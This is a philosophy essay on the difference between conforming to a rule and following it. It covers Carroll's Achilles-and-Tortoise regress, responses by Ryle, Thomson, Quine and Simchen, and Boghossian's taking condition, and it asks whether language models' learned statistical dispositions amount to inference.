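# Rule-following, Carroll's regress and whether statistical dispositions amount to inferring

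## Conforming to a rule and following it

Rule-following, a topic in the philosophy of mind and language, concerns the difference between behaviour that merely matches a rule and behaviour in which someone goes by the rule. Ludwig Wittgenstein opened the subject in his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). The most widely discussed commentary on it is Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022). Rules of inference, by which people draw conclusions from what they already believe, are a difficult case because applying any rule to a situation already seems to require some inference. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a new possible case of rule-following. They often output just the conclusions that the rules of logic allow, although nobody wrote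 those rules into them.

Suppose three systems receive the same two sentences, "It rained" and "If it rained, the streets are wet". The first is a printed table that lists pairs of sentences, with a single sentence beside each pair. Somebody finds the row for this pair and reads off "The streets are wet". The second is a computer program that checks whether one sentence has the form "if A, B" and the other is identical to A. If so, it prints B. The third is a student, who thinks for a moment and gives the same answer.

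All three answers agree with modus ponens, the rule that from a claim *p* and a claim "if *p*, then *q*" one may infer *q*, whatever the claims are about. In *Epistemic Rules*, the philosopher Paul Boghossian (2008) gives an example from physics in which someone learns that a certain space-time lacks a Cauchy surface if it is Malament-Hogarth, then learns that it is Malament-Hogarth, and concludes that it lacks a Cauchy surface. A reader who knows neither term can still be confident of the step.

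### Conforming, being guided, following

A system conforms to a rule when its outputs match what the rule prescribes, whatever the reason. The table, the program and the student all do so here. This is a weak similarity, because any stretch of behaviour conforms to infinitely many rules. The answer "The streets are wet" also fits the rule "repeat whatever comes after the comma", and a system that did only this would pass this test and many like it. It would fail when given the premises "It snowed" and "If it rained, the streets are wet", because nothing about the streets follows from them.

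Following a rule does not require perfect conformity either. The student may mishear "rained" as "drained" and not realize that the rule applies, or may realize that it applies but misspeak. A teacher would not conclude from either mistake that the student doesn't follow modus ponens. Boghossian, who describes both kinds of failure, concludes that conforming to a rule is neither necessary nor sufficient for following it.

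A thousand simple sentences can form a million conditionals, so the table needs a million rows to cover them, and a misprint in one row leaves the others unchanged. The program covers the same cases with one instruction, and altering that instruction changes every answer of this form at once. Unlike the table, the program is guided by the rule, in the sense that it produces its outputs because of something in it that embodies the rule. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum use "guided" this way when they write about transitions between thoughts that are guided by rules built into the architecture of a cognitive system.

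Two programs can produce the same outputs while being guided by different rules. Another programmer might have the machine rewrite "if A, B" as "not A, or B" and then strike out "not A" whenever it receives A. The two programs would print the same sentence for every pair, so each conforms to the other's rule, but they use different procedures to produce it. To find out which program is running, someone has to examine the machine's internal workings.

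A person who follows a rule conforms to it because they accept it, so a departure from the rule counts as their own mistake. *Epistemic Rules* breaks this down into four marks: the person has somehow accepted the rule; they act correctly or incorrectly relative to that acceptance; the acceptance explains why they act as they do; and it gives them a reason that makes sense of the action from their own point of view. Boghossian calls the last mark rationalization and denies that a calculator has it. The calculator has, in a thin sense, "internalized" addition, and this explains the numbers it displays, but addition is not its reason for displaying them, because a calculator does not act for reasons.

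It takes less to rationalize an action than to justify it. A gambler who accepts that black is due after a long run of reds, and bets everything on black, follows a bad rule. The bet is foolish, but it is correct according to the rule the gambler accepts. Boghossian (2005), in *Rules, Meaning and Intention*, takes rule-following to be distinctive because one can assess the behaviour against a commitment the person has taken on, as well as against standards that apply to everyone.

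The two kinds of assessment are easy to confuse. Boghossian imagines Nora, who has a hunch at the roulette table and puts all her money on 36. We can call her belief that 36 will win irrational because she has no evidence for it, but she may not have been following any rule, even a bad one. Similarly, a proofreader can use modus ponens to mark a row of the printed table as wrong without supposing that the table follows modus ponens. A machine's wrong answer can be a failure by the standards of its makers and users. Whether it could also be the machine's own mistake depends on what it takes to accept a rule, and philosophers disagree about that.

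### Logic and inference

Logic books call modus ponens a "rule of inference", which obscures the difference between logical consequence and inference. Logical consequence is a relation between claims. "It rained" and "If it rained, the streets are wet" together imply "The streets are wet", and would do so even if nobody had ever thought about rain. Inference is an event in which a thinker comes to accept one claim on the basis of others they already accept.

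Harman (1984) argued in *Logic and Reasoning* that people should not always infer what their beliefs imply. He describes reasoning as a procedure for revising beliefs, which can involve giving up old ones as well as adding new ones. Suppose the student believes both premises, looks out of the window and sees dry streets. The premises still imply that the streets are wet, since implication has no exceptions, but the student would do better to give up one of the premises than to accept the conclusion. Modus ponens does not settle which to do, because it is a pattern of implication and not a rule for revising beliefs.

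Harman's other reason is clutter. Every belief has endless consequences, most of them worthless. From "It rained" it follows that it rained or the moon is made of cheese, and that it rained or the moon is made of chalk. A finite mind that stored as many of these as it could would have no room left for anything useful. Harman also allows that a person may knowingly keep inconsistent beliefs for a while, if there is no easy way to repair them and no time to look for a better one. He still felt, "perhaps irrationally", that logic must have something special to do with reasoning, but he presented his own attempt to say how as a failure.

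Boghossian hedges when he formulates modus ponens as a guide to belief, with "other things being equal" in his 2005 paper and "prima facie" in his 2008 paper. So a student who sees that a conclusion follows but declines to believe it has not necessarily broken the rule. A test that counts only the conclusions people draw would miss this.

Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, adopts Harman's sense of reasoning and illustrates it with an example. He wakes, recalls that it rained in the night, and combines this with his knowledge that if it rained, the streets are wet. He concludes that they are wet and chooses his shoes accordingly. The inference is quick and takes little attention, but it is conscious and voluntary. He places it between the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's automatic "System 1" and effortful "System 2" thinking, and calls it "System 1.5". Boghossian also holds that the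 thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion, a requirement known as the taking condition.

Engineers use "inference" differently. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines inference in a large language model as using the trained model to generate a response to a prompt, and in older machine learning as making predictions by applying a trained model to new examples. A spam filter that labels an e-mail performs inference in this sense, and so does a language model that produces gibberish. The Council of Europe's glossary *AI Systems* also uses the verb, defining an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The engineering term covers every run of a trained model, whatever happens inside, so none of this bears on whether a machine infers as the student does.

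### Dispositions, and whose they are

One way to explain the student's acceptance of modus ponens is as a disposition. A disposition is what a thing would do in given circumstances, whether or not they ever arise. A glass is disposed to shatter when struck, even if nothing ever strikes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) sets out the simplest analysis and its problems. On this analysis, a thing is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M if C were the case.

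Interference causes problems for the simple analysis of dispositions. A glass wrapped in packing material would not break if struck, but most people would still call it fragile. A styrofoam dish is not fragile, but it would break if struck within earshot of someone who hates the sound and tears up any dish that makes it. Some philosophers think such cases refute the simple analysis, while others reply that the circumstances only need to be described more carefully. Both kinds of interference also occur in reasoning. A fever can keep a capable student from drawing an obvious conclusion, and a neighbour who whispers the answer can make an incapable student look competent.

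Dispositions are attractive here because they extend beyond past behaviour. The student is ready to draw conclusions from sentences that nobody has yet shown them. An apparent shortcoming is that a disposition concerns what someone would do, and it is not obvious how to get from that to what they ought to do under a rule.

A disposition can belong to a person or to a part of the person. Philosophers call a description person-level when it applies to the whole person, as when someone recognises a painting or judges the winner of a contest. When a neuroscientist writes that a region of the brain recognises faces, or that the early visual system judges depth from the difference between the two eyes' images, the description applies to a part of the person and is subpersonal. Daniel Dennett introduced the distinction in *Content and Consciousness* (1969). Boghossian's account of rule-following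 is about the person. He insists that he himself, and not a part of his brain, reasons about what to believe.

Researchers disagree about how far the person level extends. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on the distinction, some philosophers reserve the person level for rational, reflective agents who can answer for what they do, which seems to leave out infants, animals and machines. Most cognitive scientists use "person" to mean just the individual or the cognitive system, and are willing to attribute competence in a language to an artificial system. Conscious awareness is a doubtful test of what belongs to the person level. English speakers say "cute old purple house" and not "purple old cute house", and it is natural to credit them with the ability to order adjectives, though most of them are unaware they have it.

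### What a language model does

A language model takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next piece of text. The pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words from a fixed list. In symbols, the model computes

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁),

the probability of each candidate for position *i* given everything before it. After "It rained. If it rained, the streets are wet. So the streets are", a model might give "wet" a probability of 0.97 and divide the rest among thousands of other tokens. The software running the model then selects a token, usually one of the most probable, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back in. Repeating this produces whole sentences and pages.

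The model is a neural network, made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes on a value computed from the sum. Most language models are transformers, in which each layer also mixes information between positions in the text, so what the network computes at the word "it" can depend on an earlier "class" or "student". The weights determine what the network does with any text.

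A network's weights are set by training rather than by hand. At the start, its predictions are useless. The training program gives the network a passage, compares its probabilities with the token that came next, and computes a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to that token. A probability of 0.9 for the right token gives a penalty of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The program then works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the penalty, and adjusts the weight slightly in that direction. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how developers repeat this over a body of text that often runs to trillions of words, and then train the network further on sample conversations and on responses that people have ranked, so that it answers questions instead of only continuing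 text.

Lightning AI's glossary entry *Inference* describes a model in ordinary use as generating outputs "without further training or updating of the model's parameters", which include its weights. The prompt, the text that the model receives and continues, varies from one conversation to the next. Because the weights are fixed, the model has a definite set of output probabilities for every prompt short enough for it to process, including prompts that nobody will ever type. It therefore has dispositions in the sense above, but they are statistical, since it is disposed to give each possible output with a certain probability.

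It is hard to say whether such a system is most like the table, the program or the student. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by searching a gigantic list of all possible exchanges, a larger version of the printed table. Millière and Buckner point out that language models are not literally like that. They store some of their training text word for word, but their capacity to do so is limited, and they also produce text that appears nowhere in it. They differ from the short program too, because no programmer gave them an instruction for modus ponens, although training may have produced something in the weights that has the same function.

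Neither a model's training objective nor its correct answers settle whether it follows a rule or only conforms to it. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that a model trained to predict tokens can only predict tokens, and so cannot reason. This is a fallacy because what shaped a system is not a full description of what the system does. Correct answers are inconclusive because a model can reach them through shallow regularities that happen to line up with the right results, as the rule about the comma did.

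Philosophers have proposed several things that might separate the student from the table: a further belief about the premises, an intention to keep to the rule, a disposition, a mechanism inside the thinker, membership in a community that corrects mistakes, or a capacity that can't be analyzed further. The first leads to a regress that Lewis Carroll described in a dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise, and the others also face difficulties. All of these proposals bear on what following a rule of inference adds to conforming to it, and on whether dispositions that a system has learned, including statistical ones, can supply that addition.

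## Carroll's Tortoise: why a rule of inference is not another premise

A student who accepts that it rained, and that if it rained the streets are wet, concludes that the streets are wet. The student has made an inference, which a printed table containing the same sentences does not do. *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), a dialogue by the logician Lewis Carroll, shows that a regress follows if we explain this difference by saying the student also believes that the first two claims, if true, guarantee the third.

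### The dialogue

Achilles has caught up with the Tortoise, although the ancient philosopher Zeno argued that he never could, and is sitting on its back. The Tortoise offers to describe another race-course. Most people think they can finish it in two or three steps, but it contains infinitely many distances, each longer than the one before. The course turns out to be a short argument from Euclid's geometry:

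- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: The two sides of this triangle are both equal to the same thing.
- Z: So the two sides are equal to each other.

Achilles and the Tortoise agree that Z follows from A and B. The Tortoise then imagines a reader who accepts A and B but does not accept C, the claim that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise asks Achilles to treat it as such a reader and to force it, by logic, to accept Z. Achilles asks it to accept C. The Tortoise does so once he has written C in his notebook, but it still does not accept Z.

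| Round | What the Tortoise accepts | What it says is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | C: If A and B are true, Z must be true. |
| 2 | A, B, C | D: If A, B and C are all true, Z must be true. |
| 3 | A, B, C, D | E: If A, B, C and D are all true, Z must be true. |

In the third round Achilles warns that "Logic would take you by the throat". The Tortoise replies that anything logic has to tell it is worth writing down, and dictates E. When the narrator passes by again some months later, they are still at work. The Tortoise counts a thousand and one steps so far, with several million to go.

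If P₀ stands for A and B together, each later premise has the form

Pₙ = if P₀, P₁, …, Pₙ₋₁ are all true, Z must be true.

Every premise contains all the earlier ones, which is why the distances on this course keep growing.

At the start, the Tortoise has accepted A and B but has not inferred Z from them. Accepting C only adds another sentence to the ones it has accepted. To use C, the Tortoise would have to infer Z from A, B and C by modus ponens. D describes this inference, but accepting D is not the same as making it. To use D, the Tortoise would have to infer Z from A, B, C and D, again by modus ponens. The student in the rain starts at round two, since "If it rained, the streets are wet" is already a premise.

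Carroll attached no moral to the story. His only known comments on it are in letters to G. F. Stout, the editor of *Mind*, which Moktefi and Abeles (2016) reprinted in a journal issue devoted to the story. Philosophers have drawn very different lessons from it, and the regress supports some of them much better than others.

### Ryle's pupil and Thomson's objection

Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, retold the story with a dull pupil in place of the Tortoise. The pupil understands an argument's premises and conclusion but doesn't see that the conclusion follows. His teacher tells him that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil recites this along with the premises and still doesn't see that the conclusion follows. Ryle thinks the teacher wrongly assumes that knowing how to reason consists in knowing certain truths. For Ryle, knowing a rule of inference is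 an ability to move from acknowledging some facts to acknowledging others. People show it by making valid inferences and by avoiding, noticing and correcting fallacies. Knowing the formulas of logic by heart is neither necessary nor sufficient for arguing well.

Ryle makes the same point about chess. A weak player could memorise every maxim a strong player knows and still play stupidly. Ryle argues that this would be possible even if knowing a maxim required considering it seriously at the right moment in the game, because the player might not see that the maxim was appropriate or how to apply it. He also argues that knowing the logicians' formulas "implicitly" would not explain good reasoning, because a fool could have the same implicit knowledge and still reason badly.

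Carroll's story illustrates the negative part of this, that further truths don't give someone the ability to use them. Ryle also holds that the missing element is know-how, and he needs separate grounds for that. An intelligent ability would stop the regress, but so would a reflex that made someone believe Z whenever they believed A and B. Ryle does have grounds for preferring know-how, since a reflex would not help anyone notice a fallacy. He did not think the matter closed, and remarked that he had met no successful attempt to solve Carroll's puzzle.

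In 1960, James Thomson agreed with Ryle that the principle of an argument cannot be one of its premises, but denied that the regress proves this. A and B entail Z whether or not anyone accepts C. The Tortoise is therefore wrong to say that it is not yet under any logical necessity to accept Z, and Achilles is wrong to go along with this by asking it to accept C. If Z already follows from A and B, the argument doesn't need C, and if Z doesn't follow, then C, the claim that it does, is false. For example, "It rained, so the moon is made of cheese" is a bad argument, and adding "If it rained, the moon must be made of cheese" makes it valid but gives it a false premise.

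Thomson also noticed that the Tortoise's reason for doubt changes between rounds. Someone who doubts C has failed to grasp something about equality, while someone who doubts D has failed to grasp the word "if", and a person could have either failure without the other. For example, a reader might trust only arguments that can be shown to be valid with a truth table, which lists every combination of true and false for the sentences involved. This reader would reject "A, B, so Z" but accept "A, B, C, so Z", and would not be committed to asking for D.

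Thomson also criticizes Achilles' use of the word "must". "If A and B are true, Z must be true" means that Z follows from A and B. When Achilles tells the Tortoise that it must accept Z, he means that it will have no choice, but logic cannot force anyone to accept a conclusion. A person may fail to notice that an argument is valid, or may give up a premise instead, as Harman's student does on seeing dry streets. Still, anyone who accepts the premises of a valid argument and denies its conclusion has accepted at least one falsehood.

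These points settle the question about validity but leave open a question about thinkers, which is the one that matters for the student and the table. The truth-table reader stops at round two by drawing Z from A, B and C without first accepting D, and so makes an inference without a premise endorsing it. The regress proves that if every inference required the thinker first to accept a separate premise, stating that the conclusion follows from everything accepted so far, no finite thinker would complete one. People do complete inferences, so there is no such requirement.

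### Practices, conventions and justifications

Peter Winch drew a broader conclusion from the regress in *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958). He argued that learning to infer is learning to do something, and that no set of explicit precepts can sum up a form of human activity. The regress supports the second claim only if "sum up" means giving someone everything they need to take part. A person who has only a list of precepts cannot yet take part, because they must also know how to apply it. The list could still describe the activity completely. The rules of chess, for example, specify every legal move, even though a player must still know how to apply them. Carroll's story doesn't show that inference, or any other practice, cannot be completely described, so Winch would need another argument for that claim.

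Quine (1936), in *Truth by Convention*, turned the regress against the view that the truths of logic hold because people have adopted conventions that make them true. There are infinitely many logical truths, so the conventions have to be general. One of those that Quine considers amounts to modus ponens: for any sentences *x*, *y* and *z*, if *x* and *z* are true, and *z* is the result of putting *x* for "p" and *y* for "q" in "if p then q", then *y* is to be true. Applying it to the wet streets takes several steps:

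1. The convention holds for all sentences.
2. So if "It rained" and "If it rained, the streets are wet" are true, and the latter has the right form, then "The streets are wet" is to be true.
3. Both sentences are true, and the latter has the right form.
4. So "The streets are wet" is to be true.

The move from lines 2 and 3 to line 4 is itself a case of modus ponens. If only the convention justifies modus ponens, someone has to apply the convention to lines 2 and 3, which takes another inference of the same kind. The move from line 1 to line 2 raises the same problem for the word "all". Quine concludes that "logic is needed for inferring logic from the conventions".

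Quine saw two ways out. People could stipulate logical truths one at a time, but he thought this was impossible because there are infinitely many. Or they could adopt conventions through their behaviour and put them into words later, just as people speak a language long before anyone writes its grammar. He conceded that this fits what people do, but he worried that it explains very little. Behaviour that involves an unstated convention is hard to tell apart from behaviour that involves none, so calling it a convention may explain nothing. The same problem arises in distinguishing following a rule from merely conforming to it.

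People could arguably stipulate logical truths one at a time. Gómez-Torrente (2020), in *On Carroll's Regress, Conventionalism and the Foundations of Logic*, describes a radical conventionalist who denies that there is any completed infinity of logical truths. On this view, people can stipulate each truth as they think of it, and there never have to be infinitely many at any given time. Quine's argument refutes the claim that explicit general conventions are the sole source of logic, but it does not refute this position, because it needs the premise about infinity that the radical conventionalist denies.

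Gómez-Torrente takes the basic lesson to be that accepting a convention about what is logically correct cannot by itself give someone the corresponding disposition to infer, if they don't already have it. Telling a person who never moves from a general claim to its instances that they may infer each instance of any general claim won't lead them to infer any instances, because what they have been told is itself a general claim. He also reports a related point that Kripke's expositors attribute to Kripke, that nobody can simply adopt a new logic, because they would have to draw consequences from the statement of the new rules in the way they always have.

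One objection is that the Tortoise cannot have understood what it accepted. Someone who accepts "if A and B, then Z", accepts A and B, and sees no reason to accept Z seems not to know what "if" means. Gómez-Torrente replies that we are meant to imagine someone who knows no logic at all, has only the conventions to go on, and so can't be expected to know what to do with them. The reply is fair, but the objection also helps his case. If understanding "if" involves being ready to draw such conclusions, then even accepting C as a premise depends on a readiness to infer, and C can hardly be the source of that readiness.

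On a sceptical reading, the Tortoise wants a justification, and its demand shows that nobody is ever fully entitled to draw a conclusion, because each statement Achilles offers to justify the step needs another to justify using it. This reading assumes that a step is legitimate only if the thinker has first accepted a statement that it is legitimate. The regress shows that nobody could meet this standard, which is as good a reason to reject the standard as to accept scepticism about inference. Choosing between these responses requires an account of what does entitle someone to infer, which the dialogue does not give.

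### Licences that cite themselves

Each of the Tortoise's licences mentions only the premises that came before it, and so leaves itself out. One could try to stop the regress with a licence that includes itself. Thomson had remarked that a conditional cannot be part of its own "if" clause, because it would have to be longer than itself. A name gets round this obstacle. Simchen (2023), in *Rules and Self-Citation*, considers a premise which, relabelled for Carroll's example, runs:

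L: From A, B and L, Z follows.

Suppose the Tortoise accepts A, B and L but denies, as usual, that Z follows from what it has accepted. It is now denying L, which it has accepted, so it contradicts itself and Achilles does not need to add another premise.

Carroll's own wording, which uses "if" instead of "follows", exposes such premises to Curry's paradox. Let K be the sentence "If A, B and K are true, the moon is made of green cheese". Assume A, B and K. Since K is true and its conditions hold, the moon is made of green cheese. We have shown, without relying on any premise, that if A, B and K are true, the moon is made of green cheese. This is what K states, so we have proved K. Anyone who accepts A and B can then conclude that the moon is made of green cheese.

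Simchen avoids this with a pair of licences that cite each other:

- M: If A, B and N are true, Z must be true.
- N: If A, B and M are true, Z must be true.

Whatever follows from some premises still follows when you add more. So a Tortoise that accepts all four premises but denies that Z follows from them must also deny that Z follows from any three of them. It must therefore deny M and N, which it has accepted. The moon argument fails for the corresponding pair about green cheese, because the conclusion then follows only from all four premises, and the pair cannot be proved from A and B alone.

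The sceptic can answer that a person may accept a rule as a true statement without accepting it as a guide to action, and that the Tortoise accepts L only as a true statement. Ryle's slogan fits this answer well: "Rules, like birds, must live before they can be stuffed." Simchen finds the answer unsatisfactory because nobody has explained, except by pointing to the Tortoise, how someone could acknowledge that a licence is in force and yet not treat the behaviour as licensed. Someone who accepts that a ship bears a certain name already treats the ship as having that name. Simchen uses self-citing licences to dramatise an incoherence that he also finds in the original Tortoise, but his case does not ultimately rest on them. He holds that a rule is a representation of behaviour, useful for explaining, predicting and teaching it, and not part of the behaviour itself. On his view, the Tortoise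 has failed to draw a conclusion, and there is no further problem about rules.

This may answer the sceptic, but it doesn't help with the student or the table. L makes it inconsistent to deny that Z follows, but a thinker could accept that Z follows and, out of inattention or exhaustion, never come to accept Z. Simchen himself allows that a failure to draw the conclusion remains. Similarly, a table with L printed in its margin would still infer nothing. His view of rules as representations also faces a problem, because two programs can produce the same outputs by different procedures, and a rule that represents only the pattern of outputs fits both equally well. To distinguish them, the rule would have to represent their inner workings too.

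Kappes (2024), in *Bolzano's Tortoise and a loophole for Achilles*, reached a similar device through an older regress. In 1837 Bernard Bolzano asked what belongs to the complete ground of a truth, meaning everything in virtue of which it is true. "It rained or it snowed" may be true because it rained. Should the ground also include the rule that a disjunction follows from either of its parts? Bolzano answered that if it must, then for the same reason it must include a rule that leads from the enlarged ground to the same truth, and so on without end, which seemed absurd to him. Kappes adds that even the whole infinite list would not be enough, because nothing in it would link the list as a whole to the truth.

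Bolzano's regress concerns what makes claims true, and would arise even if there were no thinkers. Carroll's has the same structure, and Kappes offers the same loophole for both. Suppose a fully explicit argument must state, among its premises, that its conclusion follows from them. No finite number of the Tortoise's licences satisfies this demand, but a premise like L satisfies it at once. Kappes worries more than Simchen does about Curry's paradox, because he thinks a version of it threatens even premises about what follows. He suggests that one might accept only the self-citing premises that match valid arguments, or change the logic, but he does not claim to have settled the matter.

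Kappes applies the idea to beliefs too. If anyone who reasons must believe that their premises support their conclusion, and this belief counts as another premise, the usual regress follows. It stops if the belief is also about itself, as in "These premises, together with this very belief, support the conclusion." Kappes leaves the notion of support for later work, but if the proposal holds up, a thinker could meet the demand for a linking belief with a finite number of beliefs, and the regress would not refute every version of that demand.

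Even so, the student who holds this belief along with the two premises has three beliefs and has not yet concluded that the streets are wet. Self-reference removes the infinity from Carroll's story, but the student still has to go from accepting the premises to drawing the conclusion, as in the first round. So Thomson was right that the infinity is a distraction. Accepting a collection of sentences, finite or infinite, is not the same as accepting another sentence on the basis of them.

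### What the regress leaves open

Something other than an accepted sentence must therefore lead the thinker from premises to conclusion. The forum essay *Created Already In Motion* makes a similar point about minds in general: a statement about what a mind should do has no effect unless the mind already has a "dynamic" that acts on such statements, which is why no argument can persuade a rock. A rule typed into a language model's prompt is also just more text, and its effect depends on what the model is already disposed to do with text. Intentions to follow a rule may also face a regress.

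A disposition is the simplest candidate. Someone disposed to accept Z on accepting A and B doesn't need to consult C, so the Tortoise has no further premise to ask for. But suppose a blow to the head leaves a man disposed to believe Z whenever he believes A and B. He also reaches Z without C. If the blow had landed a little differently, the same premises would have made him believe that the triangle was blue, and that conclusion would have seemed no stranger to him than Z.

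## Concluding that the streets are wet: the taking condition

The man with the head injury reaches Z because he believes A and B, but he has no idea that they support it. Boghossian thinks a transition like this is not an inference. On his view, a thinker who infers must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that. This requirement, the taking condition, sounds like common sense, and it would separate the student from the printed table. But taking the premises to support the conclusion looks very much like accepting C, and the Tortoise accepted C without going on to infer Z.

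### The rain example

Boghossian works with the inference he makes on waking after a wet night:

1. It rained during the night.
2. If it rained during the night, the streets are wet.
3. So the streets are wet.

Boghossian places this inference at "System 1.5". It takes hardly more effort than turning toward a sudden noise, but it is as much an act of the whole person as checking a complicated proof. He makes his claims only about reasoning at that level and above, so it is no objection to him that the visual system works out distances without taking one thing to support another.

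The example involves only beliefs, but people also infer from claims they merely suppose, sometimes hoping to refute them. In *Comment on Paul Boghossian*, Wright (2013) extends the account to these cases by letting the thinker accept the conclusion only within the supposition.

### From Frege's remark to the condition

Someone who judges (3) after judging (1) and (2) has not necessarily inferred it, even if the earlier judgements caused the later one. In an example Boghossian borrows from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, a man's belief that he sees Aline makes him drop his coffee. The coffee stains his shirt, and he comes to believe that his shirt is stained. His belief about Aline helps to explain his belief about the shirt, but he did not infer the second from the first. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, because the right cause produces the right effect in the wrong way.

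Boghossian thinks that requiring a more direct cause would not solve the problem raised by the coffee example. He describes a habitually depressed man who, whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", immediately thinks that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought directly causes the second, but the man has not inferred the second from the first.

Boghossian finds the missing element in a remark by Gottlob Frege, the founder of modern logic, that to infer is to make a judgement "because we are cognisant of other truths as providing a justification for it". According to *Fregean Inferences*, Frege regarded logic as the study of inference and inference as an act, whereas logicians now usually study the relation of consequence between claims. The article cites the logician Dag Prawitz, who attributes to Frege a view that Carroll's story also suggests: an inference is first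 of all a transition from some judgements to another, not a judgement that the conclusion follows.

Boghossian amends Frege's remark in two ways. People can infer from falsehoods, so the thinker need only judge the premises true. People can also reason badly, and "cognisant" implies that the justification really exists, so he replaces it with "taking", which can be mistaken. The final condition is that inferring "necessarily involves the thinker taking his premises to support his conclusion", and that the thinker draws the conclusion "because of that fact". Someone who sees that the rain supports (3), but believes (3) only because a neighbour mentioned the puddles, satisfies the first part but not the second.

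### Why anyone would want it

Boghossian's main argument is that reasoning is something people do, with the aim of finding out what their beliefs support. In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (2018), he connects this with responsibility. People hold each other responsible for how well they reason but not, except indirectly, for how well they digest food, because digestion is not under their control. In *What Reasoning Might Be* (2016), Valaris contrasts reasoning with a case closer to thought. He points out that we call someone who infers badly hasty or biased, whereas misreading a face is more like falling for a visual illusion.

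Boghossian adds that the condition would explain two puzzling facts. Some inferences are deductive, meant to guarantee their conclusions, and others are inductive, meant only to make them likely. A scientist may not mind being told that her inference does not guarantee its conclusion, but a mathematician should. Both might have the same premises and conclusion, so the difference seems to lie in how each takes them to be related.

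The other fact is that some inferences seem impossible to make. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. No ordinary person could infer it in a single step from the Peano axioms, the basic principles of arithmetic, even if they were willing to be irrational. Boghossian's explanation is that no ordinary person could take the axioms to support the theorem without relying on a proof.

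### Taking as believing

If taking is a belief, Boghossian must have had a further belief when he woke up. He considers three candidates for its content:

- My judging (1) and (2) supports my judging (3).
- (3) follows from (1) and (2).
- A single long conditional, with (1) and (2) joined together in its "if" part and (3) as its "then" part.

The belief about judging gets his reason wrong, because his reason for thinking that the streets are wet is the rain, not a fact about his own mind. The belief that (3) follows from (1) and (2) avoids this problem. The philosopher Philip Pettit argued that robots without beliefs of this kind cannot reason, because they cannot ask themselves whether one claim is consistent with another. But such a belief seems too sophisticated for many people who reason. Boghossian imagines a boy, Luke, playing hide-and-seek, who sees Drew's bicycle leaning against a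 tree. Luke thinks that Drew would not have left it there if he were hiding behind that tree, so Drew must be behind the hedge. Luke probably lacks the concept of one proposition following from another.

The long conditional requires no such concept, but it has the same form as Carroll's C. If it is a premise, the taking condition applies again to the inference from all three premises, and Carroll's regress follows. If it is a background belief instead, we need to know what distinguishes premises from background beliefs. The natural answer is that the conclusion rests only on the premises, but a theory of inference has to explain what it is for a conclusion to rest on a belief.

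A similar problem, which Boghossian calls the "ingress" regress, concerns how a thinker comes to have the belief. *Against the Taking Condition* (McHugh and Way 2016) discusses the belief that fingerprints on a weapon support the conclusion that the butler did it. Nobody perceives support the way they perceive a fingerprint. A detective would normally infer it from a general principle, such as that a person whose fingerprints are on a weapon probably used it. But by the taking condition, that inference requires another belief about support, which the detective would also need to have reached. Knowing the general principle without inference would not help much, since the detective would still have to apply it to this butler.

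Boghossian's "egress" regress starts once the thinker already believes that the premises support the conclusion. As Smithies explains in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, the thinker must then reason from "P supports Q" and "P" to "Q". This is itself an inference, and if every inference requires an earlier one of this kind, nobody can make any.

### Intuitions, rules and possibilities

In this debate, an intuition is an impression that something is so, which can persist even in someone who knows it is false. For example, someone who has learned that the whole numbers and the even numbers can be paired off exactly may still have the impression that there are more whole numbers. People need to justify their beliefs but not their intuitions, so if taking is an intuition, the ingress regress does not start. Boghossian nevertheless rejected this proposal in 2012, because he could not see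 how the intuition would entitle him to conclude (3) unless he inferred something from it.

By 2018 Boghossian thought he could answer both regresses. In answer to the first, he held that a thinker simply has a vivid impression that whenever premises of the modus ponens form are true, the conclusion must be true as well. For the step from the taking state to the conclusion, he gives the example of a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to his left and a forehand if it comes to his right. The intention guides his strokes without his having to reason from it.

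Smithies replies that the player does reason from his conditional intention. The player hits a backhand because he believes that the ball is coming to his left, and this belief combines with the conditional intention to produce an intention to hit a backhand now. He has no time to go through these steps consciously, but Smithies sees no reason why inference must be conscious. The example shows that a general state can guide someone without deliberation. Boghossian also needs it to show that such guidance is not a form of inference, which is the point in dispute. Smithies has not refuted Boghossian either, and admits that he has no argument that non-inferential guidance is incoherent.

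Valaris gives a reason to doubt that taking could be an intuition. Suppose Tom believes that certain spots on a person's face are the mark of a demon, and that anyone who has them will soon die. He sees the spots on Bob's face and concludes that Bob will soon die. The spots are actually symptoms of an advanced disease, so they do support Tom's conclusion, and Tom is justified in believing that Bob has them. Valaris thinks Tom's reasoning is still faulty, because he irrationally takes the spots to support the conclusion. Unlike a belief, an intuition can't be irrational. So treating taking as an intuition would stop the regress only by making it impossible to criticize the taking as irrational.

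On another proposal, which requires no extra state at the time of the inference, Boghossian takes (1) and (2) to support (3) if he would give them as his reasons when asked. He objects that what someone would say later may be good evidence of why they formed a belief, but cannot make it the case that one belief caused another. In 2012 he preferred to explain taking as accepting a rule, here modus ponens, although he ended by treating rule-following as a capacity that nobody can analyse further.

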